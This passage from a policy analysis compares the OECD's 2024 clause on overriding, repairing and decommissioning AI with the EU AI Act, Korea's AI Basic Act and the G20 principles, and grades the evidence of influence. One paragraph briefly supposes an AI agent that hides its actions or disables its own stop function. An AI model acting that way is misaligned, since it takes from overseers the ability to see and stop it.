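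In other respects the Act is narrower than the clause. These duties apply only to high-risk systems, whereas the clause covers all AI. The flattering version of GPT-4o, as a general chatbot, would probably have fallen outside both articles. Article 20 also applies only when a system breaches the Act or poses a risk, not whenever it shows undesired behaviour. A provider would have no duty under Article 20 to repair a system that met every legal requirement but did things its users found odd or unhelpful.

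The Act also leaves some discretion, because Article 14(4) requires the abilities it lists only "as appropriate and proportionate", which is close to the OECD's "as appropriate". In its summary above the article, the European Commission omits this qualifier and writes that humans must be able to override the system, but it warns that such summaries are not legally binding. The Act gives more guidance than the OECD clause on what is appropriate, because it requires oversight measures to match the system's risks, level of autonomy and context of use.

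Neither article mentions systems that resist being stopped. But people must be able to oversee a high-risk system "effectively" while it is in use, and a provider could hardly claim that they can if the system is an agent that hides its actions or disables its own stop function. The argument that systems should not be able to defeat an override therefore has a firmer basis in EU law than in the OECD's clause.

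Article 14 bars deployers of remote biometric identification, such as systems that recognise faces in a crowd, from acting on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. This is useful where a mistake, such as a wrongful arrest, is hard to undo. But EU or national law can waive the requirement as disproportionate in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, all areas where a false match can do great damage.

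### Why the EU's rules did not come from the clause

The clause cannot be the source of Articles 14 and 20 of the EU's AI Act, because the Act was adopted first. After the political agreement of December 2023, the EU adopted the Act on 13 March 2024, according to the Council of Europe's (2024) explanatory report on its own AI treaty. The OECD's Digital Policy Committee approved its draft revision only on 4 April. The official starting dates could suggest the opposite order, since the Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, three months after the OECD adopted the clause.

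If either text influenced the other, the EU's AI Act is more likely to be the source. The OECD knew the Act well enough to describe its rules on transparency and technical documentation in the April 2024 report to its Council. But it did not mention Article 14 when it proposed the override clause, even though the Act was nearly finished and its stop button was an excellent example of what the OECD was recommending. The idea of overriding a system is too common for its presence in both texts to show that either borrowed from the other.

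The earlier agreement on the Act may also explain why EU governments had no reservations about the substance of the OECD's draft when they examined it on 23 April 2024. They had already accepted stricter duties for the systems that worried them most.

### A delay until December 2027

Neither article applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed both in July 2026. All the Act's rules were originally due to apply by 2 August 2027. The rules for high-risk systems will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for products under Annex I.

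The EU's reasons for delay were practical. The technical standards, national authorities and procedures for checking compliance were all late, which made the burden on companies heavier than expected. That is a fair argument for some delay, since a manufacturer needs to know how an inspector will judge its stop function, but people will keep using high-risk systems in the meantime.

If a high-risk system is already on the market when the rules start to apply, they will cover it only if its design changes significantly afterwards. For example, Articles 14 and 20 will never apply to high-risk hiring software that a company starts selling to private employers in November 2027 and never significantly redesigns. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design has not changed. The OECD's clause is not binding, but it is broader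 than the law on this point because it has no exception for older systems.

The EU also narrowed the range of products that count as high-risk. AI in a product can be high-risk as a "safety component", and the amended law ties a safety function to the purpose of preventing or reducing risks to people's health and safety or to property. In a lift, software that keeps the doors from closing on someone would have a safety function, but software that only shortens waiting times would not. This change probably reduces the number of products whose AI needs a stop function under Article 14.

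Machines, including factory robots, are now to be covered through machinery law instead of directly by the high-risk rules. The Commission must add AI requirements to that law by 2 August 2028. These must reflect Article 14, among others, but not Article 20, presumably because machinery law has its own rules for correcting and recalling faulty products.

Providers and deployers also no longer have to ensure that their staff, including those who are supposed to intervene, understand AI well enough. They only have to take measures to support that understanding. The EU argued that the stricter duty did not suit every company and particularly burdened small ones. However, operators need to be able to recognise a bad output to know when to stop a system.

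Authorities will be able to enforce the high-risk rules once they apply. The EU's AI Office, which supervises some systems itself, can fine companies and order them to correct a system. If a company does not comply, the AI Office can demand up to 5 percent of the company's average daily income or turnover for each day of delay. For a company with a turnover of €3.65 billion a year, or €10 million a day, that is up to €500,000 a day. The AI Office must publish its decisions and name the companies, so the public should learn about at least some failures to repair a system.

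### A duty to correct that already applies

One EU rule on correcting AI systems took effect on 2 December 2026. The same regulation bans AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban covers systems intended for this purpose. It also covers other systems if such output is foreseeable and reproducible and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards to prevent it and to correct observed or reported misuse.

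A company that offers an image generator therefore needs a working way to repair it, at least for this kind of harm. The company might train the model to refuse certain requests, filter the images and look for signs of abuse. If users find a way around the filters, the company should make further corrections.

The EU expects these corrections to be reasonable for the system in question, taking into account how the provider released it, for example as open source. This is realistic for downloadable models, but it also means a developer that gives up control by publishing a model's weights may have to correct less afterwards.

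The spread of "nudification" apps, which the EU cites as the urgent reason for acting, is enough to explain this ban. The recitals on the ban refer to EU criminal law and the Charter of Fundamental Rights, not to the OECD. A link to the OECD's override clause is still possible, since the EU adopted the ban more than two years after the OECD adopted the clause.

### Korea's AI Basic Act

Korea is a better place to look for the clause's influence. In its 2024 review, the OECD named Korea among the Adherents that had used the AI Principles as a foundation for their national AI strategies and governance. Korea enacted its AI Basic Act on 21 January 2025, and it took effect on 22 January 2026.

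The closest provision is Article 34, on "high-impact" AI. CSET's translation, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), defines this as systems that could significantly affect human life, safety or fundamental rights and are used in certain fields, including energy, drinking water, health care, nuclear facilities, transport, hiring, lending and student assessment. The definition probably covers a hospital's system for ranking patients and a bank's credit scoring, but not an ordinary chatbot.

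Lawyers summarise the duty in Article 34 differently. The Korean firm Shin & Kim writes that businesses must "ensure human supervision and oversight" of high-impact systems that they provide or build into their products. Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) describes the requirement as "a mechanism for human intervention and supervision", which would give Article 34 the same function as the OECD's "overridden". Supervision, unlike intervention, can be limited to reviewing past decisions, so under Shin & Kim's reading a business might be able to comply through review alone.

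Either way, the duty is less specific than the EU's. Businesses must arrange the oversight, but neither summary specifies who may stop a system, what should prompt them to do so, or whether the system must halt in a safe state. Shin & Kim also list a risk management plan and a plan for protecting users. A company could use these to prepare for repairs or withdrawal, but the list names neither.

Businesses must also make a preliminary assessment of whether their AI is high-impact, and they can ask the minister to confirm the result. A company that wrongly decides its system does not qualify may never set up the mechanism.

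The South Korean government has put much of the detail in lower-level rules and guidance. Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations* describes a draft notice on businesses' responsibilities. The notice covers human oversight and would require businesses to publish core information about their governance, which could let outsiders check whether a company has put anyone in charge of stepping in. The National Information Society Agency issued practical guidelines on high-impact AI the day the Act took effect, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea*.

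Article 32 covers the safety of very large systems. According to Cooley, the science ministry set the threshold at 10²⁶ computing operations for training in its legislative notice for the Act's enforcement decree, ten times the level at which the EU presumes a model belongs in its strictest category. Companies whose systems exceed the threshold may have to manage risks and protect users throughout the system's life cycle.

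A second draft notice, on these safety duties, sets reporting deadlines, which Baker Botts lists as three months for the first report, one month after a material change or a new risk, seven days after a serious incident, and annual reports after that. These rules are the most relevant to loss of control because they are aimed at the most capable systems, but a company can report an incident on time without having been able to stop it.

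The safety notice was still a draft on 24 August 2026, when BSA, an association of software companies, asked the ministry in *「인공지능 안전성 확보 의무 이행방법에 관한 고시」 제정안에 관한 의견서* (2026) to postpone it until the government had finished revising the Act. The request is understandable because companies would otherwise have to adapt twice, but another delay would leave the duty without detailed rules on how to carry it out.

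Korea also issued new national ethics principles for AI on 21 August 2026. The document, *대한민국 인공지능 윤리원칙* (관계부처 합동, 2026), is a joint statement by the ministries concerned of shared values for everyone who develops or uses AI. Its opening section on challenges lists excessive dependence on AI, weaker human autonomy, changes in jobs and disinformation, among other concerns. It does not list loss of control of AI systems, which was the OECD's reason for proposing the clause.

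The evidence that the clause influenced the Basic Act is therefore weak. In CSET's translation, Article 1 gives the Act's purposes as protecting human rights and dignity, improving the quality of life and strengthening national competitiveness, and does not mention the OECD. Human oversight was also a familiar idea in AI policy by 2025, and Korean legislators could have taken it from the EU or from Principle 1.2 of the Recommendation, which explicitly mentions oversight. Whatever its origin, the duty is easier to enforce than the OECD's text, because the version of the Act published by the Ministry of Science and ICT (2026) includes articles on investigations and administrative fines.

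### The G20 text of 2019

Some large countries, including China and India, have never adhered to the Recommendation. Both belong to the G20, whose leaders welcomed the G20 AI Principles in June 2019. The G20 drew these principles from the Recommendation five years before the OECD added the override clause, so they do not contain it.

Revising the Recommendation does not change the G20 text, which the G20's members would have to update themselves. The 2026 edition of the Recommendation still mentions only the G20 principles of June 2019. This suggests that the G20 has not adopted a new version, though an omission from a background note is weak evidence. If the two texts are confused, a government that endorses the G20's 2019 principles may appear to support the OECD's current ones without having accepted the clause.

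### How the definition of an AI system spread

The OECD's definition of an AI system provides an example of good evidence of influence. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, adopted a treaty on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law on 17 May 2024. In its explanatory report, the Council of Europe states that the treaty's definition comes from the one the OECD adopted on 8 November 2023. The drafters chose it because they thought highly of the OECD's work and wanted countries to use the same terms, so that they could apply different agreements consistently.

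The Council of Europe also credits "the latest work of OECD" as the inspiration for its list of the phases of an AI system's lifecycle, from planning to retirement. It then repeats almost word for word the OECD's statement that people may decide to retire a system at any point while it is in operation, so a little of the OECD's thinking about decommissioning did reach the treaty's drafters. But in that statement the Council only describes when someone may retire a system, and does not ask anyone to make sure that they can.

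OECD representatives also took part in the negotiations, so the OECD's ideas could have reached the drafters that way. Together with a named source and matching wording, this makes a very strong case that the drafters drew on the OECD's work. None of these three kinds of evidence links the override clause to the EU's or Korea's law.

The evidence for the EU AI Act is slightly less direct. The OECD reported that the Act had adopted its updated definition. The European Commission's *Recital 12* states that the definition should be "closely aligned with the work of international organisations working on AI". The timing fits well, since the OECD updated its definition only about a month before the EU's negotiators reached agreement. The OECD writes of a "window of opportunity" for the update in 2023 without explaining the phrase, but the EU's negotiations are the most likely reason for the timing.

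Korea's definition is harder to trace. In CSET's translation, an AI system infers predictions, recommendations and decisions that affect "the real and virtual environment", with various levels of autonomy and adaptability. The reference to adaptability resembles the OECD's 2023 definition. But the OECD replaced "real" with "physical" that year, and the Korean examples of outputs do not include "content", which the OECD used to make clear that its definition covers generative AI. The drafters may have combined the OECD's old and new versions, or the translator may have preferred "real". Either way, the structure is similar enough to make the OECD a plausible source, perhaps through another country's law.

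Timing helps explain why the definition spread further than the clause. The OECD finished the definition before the EU and the Council of Europe settled their texts. It adopted the clause after the EU agreed on its Act and two weeks before the Council of Europe adopted its treaty. The list of documents that the treaty's negotiators took into account gives the Recommendation's date as 2019.

The definition was also easier to adopt than the clause. Every AI law needs a definition, and a shared one spares companies from working out whether the same product counts as AI in each country. Adopting the definition does not commit a government to any safeguard. The clause calls for a safeguard, but its wording is too vague for a law that imposes fines. Judges would need to know how much harm is "undue" and who decides when a shutdown is "needed". Legislators would have to rewrite the clause to make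 it usable, which would make its origin harder to recognise.

On its overview page, the OECD names the EU, the Council of Europe, the United States and the United Nations as users of its definition of an AI system and its AI lifecycle in laws and guidance. It describes the influence of the principles and related tools more generally, saying that they help countries shape policies and risk frameworks.

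### Why influence is hard to prove

Some policies cited in the OECD's 2024 review are reasonable examples of governments doing what the AI Principles recommend, but they cannot be results of the Principles because they came first. As evidence of how Adherents were implementing the transparency principle, the OECD cited a French law of 2016, which is three years older than the Principles. It also named Japan's AI R&D Guidelines among national guidelines that were "largely aligned" with the Principles, though Japan had drafted them in 2017 for the international discussions that preceded the Principles.

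International agreements often let countries comply through laws they already have. Many obligations in the Council of Europe's treaty, for instance, are to "adopt or maintain" measures. The override clause also allows this. If a country's road safety law already requires that drivers be able to switch off automated steering, the government may not need a new rule for that system.

The available statistics do not show how many initiatives address the clause. By January 2024 the OECD's database held 1,020 AI policy initiatives from 70 jurisdictions. In its review, the OECD counted more than 300 initiatives related to Principle 1.1 and about 400 related to recommendation 2.2, but gave no number for Principle 1.4, which contains the clause. That number would also have included initiatives on other subjects, ranging from cybersecurity to crash safety.

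Figures can also change without any change in the law. When Giardini and Fritz re-sorted national rules to match the revised Principles, the share under Principle 1.4 fell by 7 percent overall and by 19 percent in Canada. Canada's share fell because existing rules now counted towards a different principle, not because the country had weakened its safety rules.

The clause's influence is even harder to trace when governments share sources. Two governments can write similar rules because they consulted the same specialists or read the same guide, such as NIST's framework.

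Drafting records would be better evidence, for example a note in which a ministry explains that it added a shutdown rule because of the 2024 revision. Distinctive wording would also help. "Override" and "human oversight" are too common to indicate much about a rule's source, but the word "repair" does not appear in Article 14, Article 20 or the relevant provisions of NIST's framework. If a national rule combined overriding, repairing and safe decommissioning in one sentence, the OECD would be a likely source even without a citation.

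The clause may have had an effect despite the lack of such evidence. An official might have used it to defend a shutdown rule that colleagues wanted to remove, and the finished law would not show it. Such influence is almost impossible to confirm from published texts.

### The grades

None of the following measures reaches the grade of documented uptake.

| Jurisdiction | Provision | Date | Legal force | Grade |
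|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | AI Act, Article 14 | Agreed December 2023; applies from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | Binding | Same function for overriding; older than the clause |
| European Union | AI Act, Article 20 | Agreed December 2023; applies from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | Binding | Same function for repair and decommissioning; older than the clause |
| European Union | Ban on AI systems that produce certain sexual material | Adopted July 2026; applies from 2 December 2026 | Binding | Same function for repair, but only for this harm; no documented link |
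| Korea | AI Basic Act, Article 34 | Enacted 21 January 2025; in force since 22 January 2026 | Binding | Same function for overriding, if "oversight" includes intervention; no documented link |
| G20 | G20 AI Principles, original version | June 2019 | Not binding | No provision |
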